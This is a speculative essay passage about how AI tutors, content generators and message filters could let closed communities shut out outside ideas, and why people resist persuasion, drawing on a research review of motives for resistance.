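People who fear manipulation may decide to stop listening permanently, and AI could make that much easier. Religious parents who want to shield their children from the wider culture now have to vet books, find like-minded families and perhaps accept worse schooling. An AI tutor could teach mathematics very well and never mention evolution. Other systems could write gripping novels that fit the family's values and screen every message the children receive. If AI did most jobs, children from closed communities would lose little by not fitting in elsewhere. If people lived much longer, the founders of such a community might never give way to a generation with different ideas.

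Many people hold some belief more dearly than any principle about how to form beliefs. If an AI told them that their faith was unfounded, they might switch to an AI that disagreed, though an optimist would say that people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to respond to evidence. All this is speculative, and the worst version depends on several large changes happening together. But people do have an incentive to keep manipulators out, because doing so becomes more reasonable as the number of skilled manipulators grows.

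Refusing to listen can be a response to the source or to the conclusion. In a review of research on how people resist persuasion, Fransen, Smit and Verlegh name three motives: a threat to one's freedom, reluctance to change, and concern about deception. Only the last fits the honest-or-hostile model. Someone with that concern should be just as wary of an unreliable source that agrees with her.

The screening AI also has its own value of h. Parents who let it decide what reaches the family are listening to a single source that no rival can contradict. They may also depend on it for their sense of how dangerous the outside world is.
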